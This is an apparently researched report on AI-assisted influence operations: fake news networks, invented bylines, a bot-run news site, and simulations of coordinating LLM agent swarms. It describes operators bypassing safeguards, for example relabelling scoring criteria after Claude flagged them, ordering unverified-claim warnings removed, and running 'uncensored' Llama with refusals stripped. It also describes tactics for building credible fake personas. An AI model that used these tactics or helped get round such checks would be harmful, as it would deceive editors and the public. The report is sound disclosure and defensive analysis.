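LKM's network consisted of news sites and the accounts that promoted them. In GTG-84005, an operation aimed at Malaysia, the news site was a small part of a system for manipulating elections. Anthropic links the system to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and says the company sold access to it. In its documents, the operator advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

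Much of Claude's work was programming. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, to build dashboards for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts. The operator also used Claude to build a targeting system that combined census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies to look for divisions over race, religion and royalty. Dashboard users could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request in support of the prime minister was for a million. The dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and a company that sells engagement has a reason to report large ones.

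The news site Malaysia Pulse dates from May 2026. Its software copied genuine Malaysian reporting, used an AI model to rewrite it several times and published the result under invented bylines. The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, after removing any mention of their source. This attribution laundering would make a Chinese state news agency's report look like independent Malaysian journalism, especially since it appeared alongside real local news that made the site look ordinary.

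The account numbers reflect the difference between the two businesses. LKM had between three and four commenting accounts for each outlet, while the Malaysian operation had about 1,000 accounts and one outlet. The Malaysian operation also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups, although Claude refused at several points.

The company that Anthropic named in this case, BBS Bilisim, denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval", according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). It said it would file a criminal complaint once an internal review had produced concrete findings. The review was to consider whether someone, possibly a person formerly associated with the company, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. The company therefore disputed who was behind the operation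 but not that it existed.

Anthropic also reported that the operator had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. The MCMC, which is also investigating the operation, denied taking part in any effort to sway political sentiment (Utusan Malaysia, *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik*, 2026). On 23 November, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the investigation had made no further progress because the regulator was still waiting for a response from Anthropic. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) also reports that an MP complained of having received the same answer on 11 November.

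### One person and a script

One person in Gaibandha, a district in northern Bangladesh, ran GTG-54006 through 29 Claude accounts. The content supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting to govern like the Taliban. Anthropic found no company or clients behind the operation, and no proof that the party directed or funded it.

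The operator wrote a program called fake_news_3.py that requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude on each run. Claude could not generate images, so another company's model probably turned the descriptions into pictures. Other software converted the material into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube weeks or months ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, the output of about 100 runs.

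LKM and Malaysia Pulse mostly slanted or relabelled real reporting, but this operator had the model make the news up. In internal notes, the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and wanted the stories kept simple "so even village people understand". The intended viewers were rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy, so a website with a convincing masthead would have been of little use. The operator planned to reach them through livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

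Of these cases, this one came closest to an outlet that runs itself, and it was also one of the simplest. Anthropic describes a fixed sequence of steps that needed little supervision, rather than an agent deciding what to do next. The operator asked for the same kind of story every time, which avoided the difficulty of keeping a model to a consistent editorial line over months.

Anthropic put the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, one level above LKM's 70 sites, because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms. Anthropic could not identify the channels that published the full output and found no evidence that it reached anyone beyond them, so the higher rating does not mean the videos had a larger audience.

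### An operation that came back

In 2024, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation that it named Stop News. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how the operation returned the following year with websites posing as the same news outlets in Africa and the UK. In French, the sites praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised France and the United States. In English, they criticised Ukraine and its supporters.

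The operators also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI thinks this combination suggests a marketing company that runs influence operations alongside ordinary advertising, much as LKM appears to have done.

VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, investigated what appears to be the same operation. It concluded that a web marketing company had probably run the false outlets as a subcontractor for African Initiative, a Russian news agency, according to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*. The sites had several thousand articles, mostly on topics such as cinema, sport and music, apparently to get other media to link to them. The Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa* reports that VIGINUM judged Moscow was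 probably directing the operation.

The operators had changed their methods by the time they returned. In 2024, they had used OpenAI's models to make an unusually large number of images, but by 2025 they mostly wanted text, including scripts for short videos in which an AI-generated newsreader presented events in Africa. They typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text, asked it for a script and then had it translate the script into French. In the most elaborate cases, they divided the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT describe a video clip for each, apparently for another company's model, though OpenAI could not confirm which one.

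A mistake in one video's French caption suggests how the rest of the process worked. The caption had "ces" instead of "ses", an error that was absent from ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI infers that the caption was transcribed from the soundtrack and that nobody with good French had checked it. Ten years earlier, such an error might have pointed to a foreign writer, but this one apparently arose between two automated steps.

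The new format drew more views than the old one but not much of a following. The main X account for the Newstop Africa brand had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. The newsreader's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and OpenAI saw no sign that people reshared the videos or that the media cited them.

In 2024, OpenAI put Stop News in Category Three, largely because some UK websites appeared to have agreed to "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictitious and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to put content on the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two.

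### Models on private machines

OpenAI and Anthropic could ban these operators because they used hosted models. CopyCop, a Russian network of more than 300 false news sites, reportedly runs its models on machines its operators control. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, reports that the network generates its articles with "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets anyone download. These versions have been altered to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. The entry describes CopyCop as the work of John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive, with support from the Kremlin.

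The network grew quickly. Euronews (2025) reported that between January and September 2025, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future found at least 200 newly registered false news sites, 141 of which posed as French. Many looked exactly like local French media and used AI to slant genuine news. Recorded Future attributed the sites to Storm-1516, a larger Russian operation that also spreads staged photos and videos. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, separately identified 139 false French sites in Dougan's network, probably including many of the same ones.

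The sites were a late addition to the campaign against France. Five of Storm-1516's false stories about the country received 55.8 million views between December 2024 and March 2025, according to NewsGuard, which had not yet found any network of fake local outlets aimed at French readers. The stories had spread without those outlets, so the number of sites is a poor guide to what the wider operation could do.

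CopyCop's operators run their own model, so no AI company can ban them or report on how they instructed it. Investigators have to start from the finished sites, where they can examine domains, hosting and shared text but learn much less about how the operators divide the work between people and software.

### State television under other names

In August 2025, Graphika described a Chinese network of 11 sites that published AI-generated summaries and translations in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. The material came from a single source, CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster. Graphika called the network Falsos Amigos, Spanish for "false friends". Most of the sites dated from the first three months of 2025, and 16 social media accounts promoted them, according to Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media*.

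The sites differed in tone and style and presented the material as their own, but they posted on CGTN's schedule to the minute. Timing can reveal the source even when an operator has a model vary the wording. VIGINUM later identified 13 sites and concluded that CGTN itself managed them. Atlantico's *Propagande à l'IA* (2026) uses the name Fawn Mianju for what appears to be the same network.

LKM seems to have invented outlets to sell space in them, whereas CGTN already had a large newsroom and a worldwide channel. CGTN's false sites made it appear that unrelated publications in several languages had reached the same view, which it could not do under its own brand.

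Russian state media have used models for a similar purpose in existing newsrooms. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users produced material for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, whose stories appeared in slightly different forms across a chain of outlets, so that each seemed to confirm the others. Another was a contractor who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service and supplied a supposedly independent Telegram channel with Kremlin-aligned stories that read like local commentary. In one Russian state-media case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

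### Managing a newsroom's staff

The Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, GTG-04001, used Claude to control human journalists. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, organised it through a real station, Radio Lengo Songo. The investigative project All Eyes On Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017.

The organiser supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It drafted criteria for scoring articles and a procedure for dismissing staff after three offences. The organiser then scored the journalists' work and asked Claude to recommend whom to keep. When Claude flagged the political element of the scoring, the organiser gave it a neutral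 label and continued.

Like the other operations, the station instructed a model to follow an editorial line. It also made following that line a condition of employment, and used the model to help enforce it on staff. The station's reporters were real people, so checking whether the bylines were genuine would not have exposed the operation.

### The cases compared

| Operation | Operator | Outlets | Supporting accounts | What the model did | Breakout category |
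|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-54002 | LKM Company, France, according to Anthropic | About 70 invented news sites | About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts | Wrote articles and rewrote real ones for different audiences | Two |
| GTG-84005 | BBS Bilisim, Turkey, according to Anthropic; the company denies it | Malaysia Pulse | About 1,000 X accounts | Built the software, rewrote news and drafted dossiers | Two |
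| GTG-54006 | One person in Bangladesh | No named outlet; livestreams and videos | Several channels on three platforms | Invented headlines and stories, and described images | Three |
| Stop News | Probably a Russian marketing company | Sites aimed at Africa and the UK | Accounts on X, YouTube and TikTok | Wrote and translated articles and video scripts | Three in 2024, later lowered to Two |
| CopyCop | John Mark Dougan, with Kremlin support | More than 300 sites | Not stated | Wrote articles on private machines | Not stated |
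| Falsos Amigos | CGTN, according to VIGINUM | 11 sites, later 13 | 16 social media accounts | Summarised and translated CGTN's output | Not stated |
| GTG-04001 | A Russian-speaking organiser in Bangui | Radio Lengo Songo | Telegram channels | Wrote scripts, posts and contracts, and helped to assess staff | Four |

Marketing or technology companies appear in three of the seven rows, which is one reason the operations often resemble search-engine marketing. LKM's internal links and the African sites' thousands of entertainment and sport articles are ordinary ways to raise a website's search ranking. Companies that already knew how to do this for shops and casinos needed only a cheap supply of articles to do it for a fake newspaper.

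The most widely heard outlet was an existing radio station, while content from the operation with 70 websites never spread beyond its own accounts. A large number of outlets is therefore better evidence that they are cheap to produce than that they have influence.

### What company reports leave out

For five of the seven cases, the main source is the company whose model the operators used. Its reports are valuable because they draw on the instructions to the model and the operators' notes, which no outsider could have seen, but they are selective.

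A company sees only the work that its own model does. Anthropic doesn't know which model drew the Bangladeshi operator's pictures, and OpenAI doesn't know which one made Stop News's videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the actor behind an operation it banned in 2024, which it called A2Z, was later behind one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings in detail. Anthropic says that it can't see what an operation does after it goes live, and from then on relies on public reporting and data from other companies.

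The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. Its September 2026 report describes nine influence operations. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, but that total also includes scams and hacking. Neither figure shows how common influence operations are, because both leave out operations that the companies dealt with privately or missed.

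The published cases probably also include too many operations that send the same distinctive instructions hundreds of times. Much of what an operator asks for, such as translating a text or building a website, might be innocent. OpenAI calls this "gray zone" activity and looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single requests. This makes repetitive operations easier to catch than small ones whose requests resemble ordinary editing.

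The same problem affects the finding that most of these operations reached few real people. Anthropic says it disrupted several of them before they could build an audience. The sample would not include operations that went undetected long enough to find readers, or any that ran on private models. The companies also have a commercial interest in showing that they are vigilant and that their products have done little damage. The individual findings may still be accurate, but they are a poor basis for estimating the average reach of AI-written outlets.

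Outside investigators have corroborated some of these cases better than others. All Eyes On Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation and independently confirmed who was involved. Graphika and VIGINUM both investigated the Chinese sites, and VIGINUM's work led OpenAI to correct its rating of Stop News. LKM's network is the most detailed case but one of the least corroborated, because it has had no comparable second investigation.

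Counts that start from websites avoid the companies' blind spots but measure something else. NewsGuard's list of AI-generated news sites had 1,271 entries in May 2025. To add a site, its analysts need clear evidence that AI produces a substantial share of the content and strong evidence that nobody supervises it properly. The site must also look like the work of human journalists and fail to disclose its use of AI clearly. In the list's early years, the evidence was often chatbot error messages that operators had published by accident.

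Many of the sites on that list exist to earn advertising revenue and have no political line, so the total is not a count of influence operations. The criteria can also exclude some influence operations. Radio Lengo Songo might not qualify because it had human staff, and a false outlet whose operator carefully edits every AI-written article might not qualify either.

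## What happens when invented reporters deal with real journalists and editors?

The French agency's 70 sites had articles, bylines and amplifier accounts but no real audience. A fabricated contributor can reach a real outlet's audience by getting the outlet to publish an article. In 2024 Nimmo said that operators struggle unless they can put content in front of people "in a way that seems credible", Michigan Public reported. An article in a real outlet seems credible because readers assume that an editor chose it and knows who wrote it. The outlet may also promote the article from its own social media accounts.

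### Seven invented writers

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI named Bogus Bylines. The operators pitched articles by seven invented writers, including Ervin B. Hoskins, Michael Harrison and Sophia Gonzalez. The writers' biographies presented them as Western freelancers, mostly American, who specialised in subjects such as the Middle East and human rights.

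*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators prepared these writers in case an editor checked on them. They had ChatGPT write a professional biography for Harrison, who also had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook. Hoskins had accounts on four platforms. An editor who searched for either name could have found earlier articles, a biography and several profiles that seemed to confirm each other.

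The operators then gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked whether it met a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, which they could approve before asking for a covering email to the editor. They typed their instructions in Persian, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). They used the model to meet the requirements of real publications, unlike the false outlets in the previous section, which used one to keep up an invented house style.

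One Hoskins column, which warned Americans about the consequences of war with Iran, appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. According to the Washington Post, the paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with material for years. Adlerstein found the column thoughtful and suitable for his readers, and because of that long relationship he did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception either.

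Hoskins posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site. Anyone can sign up to post there, and staff do not review posts before publication. The section's rules forbid "Pretending to be someone you're not", but the posts were still up when NPR reported on the case. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News, and later took down their author pages.

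OpenAI did not name any of the outlets, but reporters found more of them by searching for the bylines. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* (2026) lists International Policy Digest, Eurasia Review and Common Dreams, among others.

Antoniuk reported that OpenAI counted almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, but *Iran Didn't Need to Buy an American Newspaper* (Brodsky, 2026) gives the number of outlets as at least 20. OpenAI's article count includes republished copies, so the operators may have written fewer separate pieces.

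### What the placements achieved

Some outlets shared the articles on their social media accounts. In August 2026, one outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram, though only a fraction of followers see any given post.

The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in Persian and English, which their accounts often posted within minutes of each other. They targeted Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain, with more than two dozen series of hostile replies. The comments usually received a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. Iran Journal reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category Four of the Breakout Scale and the comments in Category Two.

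This comparison supports Nimmo's argument about distribution, because the operators had the same model for both jobs and did much better when someone else supplied the audience. But the scale exaggerates the difference, because publication in an established outlet can put an operation in Category Four even if hardly anyone reads the article.

The operators exaggerated their results too. In internal reports, they measured the success of their comments by the views on the posts they had commented on, which OpenAI called misleading. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running campaigns for hire, though it could not identify the firm. Such a firm would have a reason to present the figures this way to a client.

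The main deception was about who wrote the articles, although The Jerusalem Post's headline calls the material "hoaxes". As Mina points out, an article could make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy while hiding who had commissioned it, so an editor could have checked every fact in such a column and still published it.

OpenAI compared the seven writers to "Alice Donovan", a journalist whom a Russian operation invented in 2017, so the method predates the AI tools. But Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text that read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years ago.

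Exposing a name did not stop the campaign. Meta had already come across "Michael Harrison" in March 2026, when it acted against an Iranian influence campaign. OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, but the latest article it found was published in October. An editor may have published an earlier submission late, or the operators may have continued without ChatGPT.

### A research centre with real staff

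OpenAI's October report also covers a Russian operation, Dark Clark, which mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran the Social Research Center, which they described as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They appear to have controlled it through an invented person, "Mia Clark".

The centre's employees were real people in Latin America who interviewed experts and wrote reports. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI found that they had worked in good faith, unaware that the operation was Russian, and that much of what the centre published appeared to be their original research. The Russian-run outlet Peace Data had used freelancers similarly in 2020. The Dark Clark operators recruited people even though they had access to a model that could write reports in seconds, perhaps because it is hard to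 interview experts and build contacts convincingly from a distance.

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But they did use ChatGPT to make some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

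OpenAI gave Dark Clark its first Category Five rating for a hoax in Peru. The operators said that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to impersonate a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

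This is the widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found, but AI-written text doesn't explain its reach. The hoax spread because a school believed an official-looking request, journalists reported a real event and a politician reacted to the news. The operators' own account is also unreliable, since OpenAI found that they had taken credit for events they did not cause. Extra's article is good evidence that an event took place at one school, but weaker evidence of who caused it.

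OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a specific group. It found possible links to Politology, also known as La Compania, which reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who was behind the Internet Research Agency. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over that network.

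Using ChatGPT for office work helped to expose the operators, because OpenAI could read their reports on the hoaxes.

### An institute with borrowed experts

The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI linked to Russian ChatGPT accounts in August 2026, offered journalists and researchers a different kind of source. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed well-known thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and portrayed Western countries negatively. Journalists can easily quote such a ranking, and their readers may never learn who compiled it.

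OpenAI examined 36 articles that the site had linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some carried the wrong author's name. A paper on migration policy, for example, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts and comments that promoted the site, and told it to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian. One of them also used it to make a profile picture for "American Observer", a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet. The channel's description included the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which suggests the operators did not have a model check everything they published.

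Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, none of whom had heard of the institute. Meta, which removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram, said the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

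Brandt writes that the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and an index. OpenAI's evidence supports a smaller role for ChatGPT. The company says the model did not generate the site's articles or country reports, and that some of the articles read like machine translations from a Slavic language. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three because most posts had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

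The institute rejected the allegations in an angry statement disputing the French newspaper Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings. Brandt notes that the statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial that it was the institute's partner, a partnership the institute's website still claimed. The institute names no founder or leader. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and when submitting articles, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

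### An invented reporter asks for an interview

An invented reporter can also contact real people to obtain quotations. In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comments on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the article's full title in advance, described the subject in loaded terms and offered only a written Q&A. It came from a generic newsroom address, and searches found no reporter of that name connected to Acutus.

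Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who investigated the site in Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, Johnston is executive director of The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit. Acutus had run articles attacking critics of the AI industry, so both Johnston and Calvin had a stake in the dispute, which is a reason to look first at the evidence that other people can check.

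Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 full-length articles in less than four months, on subjects from Senate races to pharmacy reform. It had no bylines, masthead or named editors. Johnston ran all 94 articles through Pangram, an AI detector, which classified 69 percent as fully AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated and the remaining three articles as human-written. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's own software gave stronger evidence.

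The code that Acutus's website sent to visitors' browsers included parts of its private editing system. One form had a box for briefing the AI on a subject before it drafted questions and the article. Another box held suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". A button labelled "Generate Story Draft" turned a topic into an article. Johnston calls the reconstruction of how these parts fitted together a best guess, but the labels leave little doubt that the software was built to have AI conduct interviews and write articles.

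The site's public data feed also contained records of how it had edited each story. An AI reviewer scored articles on criteria such as style and the accuracy of quotations, and flagged problems for someone, presumably a person, to resolve. The median time between resolving the first problem and the last was 44 seconds, and the median time from then to publication was 10 seconds. The reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 stories was still "needs_revision" when Acutus published them.

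The 44 seconds do not cover the whole editing process, since an editor could have read the article before dealing with the first problem. Even so, that is very little time to check a source or phone someone the article quotes.

Acutus's fake writers gathered genuine quotes from real people, according to Tom's Hardware. A reply from someone like Calvin would have given an automated article original material, which rewritten news lacks. Acutus also offered its stories free to other publishers as a wire service, so a local paper could have run one without dealing with "Michael Chen".

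Model Republic reports links between Acutus and Targeted Victory, a political consultancy that it describes as central to a $125 million political operation by OpenAI. In its headline, it writes that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding" the site. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates.

The editing form and review records show how Acutus produced its articles, but not who paid for them. The funding claim is an inference, as the word "appears" indicates. A consultancy usually has several clients, so a link to the consultancy would not by itself prove that the super PAC paid for the articles. Futurism's *Pressing Matter*, a later article, calls the OpenAI links "eyebrow-raising". It adds that the code mentioned a "reporter agent" and that the site remained obscure despite repeated promotion on social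 media.

### A false story about false newspapers

In July 2026, a site called The Editorial fooled journalists without contacting them. It published a false story in which a company bought struggling weekly newspapers in Alabama and replaced their staff with AI, after which each newsroom closed. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, a blog post by someone who believed the story, says that it was decently written and seemed to have good sources.

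The subject probably helped, because journalists readily share stories about threats to their own industry. This story was also close to the truth. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* (2026) describes Futurism's investigation of Brown Brothers Media, an Australian-run company that had acquired dozens of legitimate publications. The company published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". An owner like this doesn't need to deceive an editor, because it already controls the publication.

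Nobody has established why The Editorial invented its story. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, asked why a spam site would bother with Alabama weeklies. Most of the site's other articles covered subjects of interest to China, such as Taiwan, from a China-friendly perspective. The blogger theorised that the newspaper story was there to attract links from trusted sites so that chatbots would trust the political articles too.

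Someone seeking a higher search ranking and more advertising revenue would also want links from trusted sites, so the newspaper story alone doesn't establish the site's purpose. The pro-China slant is harder to explain as ordinary spam. But the site's apparent owner is a Finnish entrepreneur with no known connection to China, and the blogger concedes that the theory may be wrong and the site could even be an experiment.

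### What editors check

Many invented contributors are created to earn fees rather than to gain political influence, and editors have learned to recognise them from cases like that of "Victoria Goldiee". Goldiee had bylines in prominent publications and pitched a story about real artists to the arts magazine Southwest Contemporary. The magazine was about to schedule the story when its publisher searched for the name and found that others had recently exposed Goldiee as a fraud.

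A search works well when somebody has already published a warning. It would have been less useful with Hoskins, whose earlier articles and profiles made the name look established. A byline in a respected publication shows only that another editor accepted the work, but contacting that editor can reveal more. According to Futurism's *Slop for Slop*, Nancy Einhart, a former editor who had published Goldiee, told one enquirer that two others had asked about the writer in the past couple of months. Einhart remembered articles that borrowed far too heavily from other publications.

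Editors can also contact the people quoted in a submission. Young Huh, a designer whom Goldiee had quoted in the magazine Dwell, said the two had never spoken. This check is much less useful for an opinion column, which may not quote anyone. To check an institute, editors can write to its listed experts or partners. An email to one of the Council on Foreign Relations experts would have raised doubts about the Burke Institute.

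Checking one concrete detail in a pitch can expose an invented reporter. In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, an editor describes a pitch about rival chicken shops from a "Joseph Wales", who claimed to be sitting in a branch of Chicken Cottage in Stratford. Stratford has no Chicken Cottage. The editor asked Wales to join a call and heard nothing more. People who receive interview requests can make the same checks, and should at least call the newsroom if a reporter will communicate only in writing. Any call with the reporter needs to be live, because the Burke Institute campaign often used AI-generated video of people talking to the camera, according to Brandt.

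Location data can also help editors spot an invented reporter. Hoskins's biography described an American, but transparency information on the social media accounts pointed to Iran. A mismatch like this is a reason to question a writer rather than reject them, since real freelancers travel and some use VPNs, which hide a user's location.

After the Hoskins column, PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Such rules may deter careless fraud, but they don't establish who the writer is, which Adlerstein's paper had needed to know. An operator could comply with a ban on AI by writing the column without it. Checking writers' identities would be more relevant, but a small weekly may not have time. A syndicator could do it once on behalf of all the papers it supplies, if it tells editors what it has checked.

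Stricter identity checks can also put some genuine contributors at risk. Mina describes a separate case in which security-linked operators used AI to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts, so an Iranian dissident may have good reason to avoid a public byline. An editor can still confirm such a writer's identity in private and publish their work under a pseudonym, as long as the newsroom can keep the real name secret.

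## Can these agents coordinate without people directing them?

In simulations, language-model agents with a shared goal have supported one another's posts without a person choosing each action. Nobody has shown that any of the operations described so far worked that way. The simulations made the task easier than it would be on a real platform. They are better evidence of how such agents would treat each other than of how the public would respond.

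### Three levels of autonomy

At the lowest level of autonomy, a person approves each article or post before it goes out. The Iranian operators behind the invented freelance writers worked this way, deciding which of ChatGPT's changes to accept.

At the middle level, a person sets up a program that requests and publishes material in batches. LKM, the French agency with about 70 sites, worked this way, and so did the operator in Bangladesh. When LKM's sites published almost identical articles at the same time, one program had probably released them all, so the sites would not have needed to coordinate.

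At the highest level, people set the goal and agents choose the tactics, such as what to post, whose posts to share and when to try something else. In the accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI have published, none of these operations reaches this level. The Malaysian operation advertised an "AI-driven" system, but people set its targets. CopyCop is harder to place because no AI company can see how its operators instruct their private models.

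An operation can have different levels of human control for different tasks. The people behind Stop News requested each video script themselves but apparently let software add the captions without checking them. People can also approve work without properly reviewing it, as the hurried checks at Acutus, the news site with the AI interviewer, suggest.

Before language models, too, coordinated accounts often followed a script rather than adapting their strategy, according to a review of earlier research in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

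The best-known warning about the highest level is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 article in *Science* by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors. A swarm here is a group of agents that keep stable identities and work towards one campaign goal. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *IO Factory* that agents could be both cheap and convincing, whereas older bots were cheap but repetitive and poor at conversation, and human staff were convincing but slow and expensive. Each account could write in its own voice and join a discussion at a different moment while promoting the same story. Readers would see what looked like many people independently agreeing, and nobody could spot the campaign from a single post or account.

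This argument about what agents could do depends on the agents coordinating and on real people responding to them. These two conditions need separate evidence, and the experiments so far mostly address coordination.

### Ten campaign agents among fifty

Orlando and colleagues built a simulated version of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents, which had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them, according to the first version of the paper (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In each of 50 rounds, every agent received recommended posts and could then post, comment, share, follow someone or stay silent.

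The researchers ran the simulation ten times in each of three conditions. In the goal-only condition, the campaign agents knew what to promote but not which other accounts were promoting it. In the known-teammates condition, they also had a list of each other's names. In the strategy-session condition, they had the list and met in private every five rounds. At these meetings they read summaries of how their posts had performed, and each agent made three recommendations. A separate agent, which never posted in public, ranked the five most popular recommendations and sent them to the group.

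To measure coordination, Orlando and colleagues mainly looked at links between the campaign agents, where a link means that one agent commented on or shared another's post. Density is the share of possible links that exist:

density = L / (n(n − 1)),

where *L* is the number of links and *n* the number of agents. Ten agents have 90 possible links, since each can respond to nine others, so a density of 0.75 means about 68 links and 0.90 means 81. Reciprocity measures how often agents return each other's attention. The researchers also scored how similar the agents' posts were in meaning and how far they shared the same posts, with 1 as the maximum for both.

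| Average result | Goal only | Known teammates | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Density of links between campaign agents | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
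| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The goal-only column is perhaps the most surprising. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the accounts and didn't know who their teammates were, yet 83 percent of their re-shares were of each other's posts. The hashtag probably explains much of this. Only campaign agents used it at first, so an agent searching for posts with it would find its teammates. Ten agents separately following the same instruction could produce this pattern without trying to cooperate.

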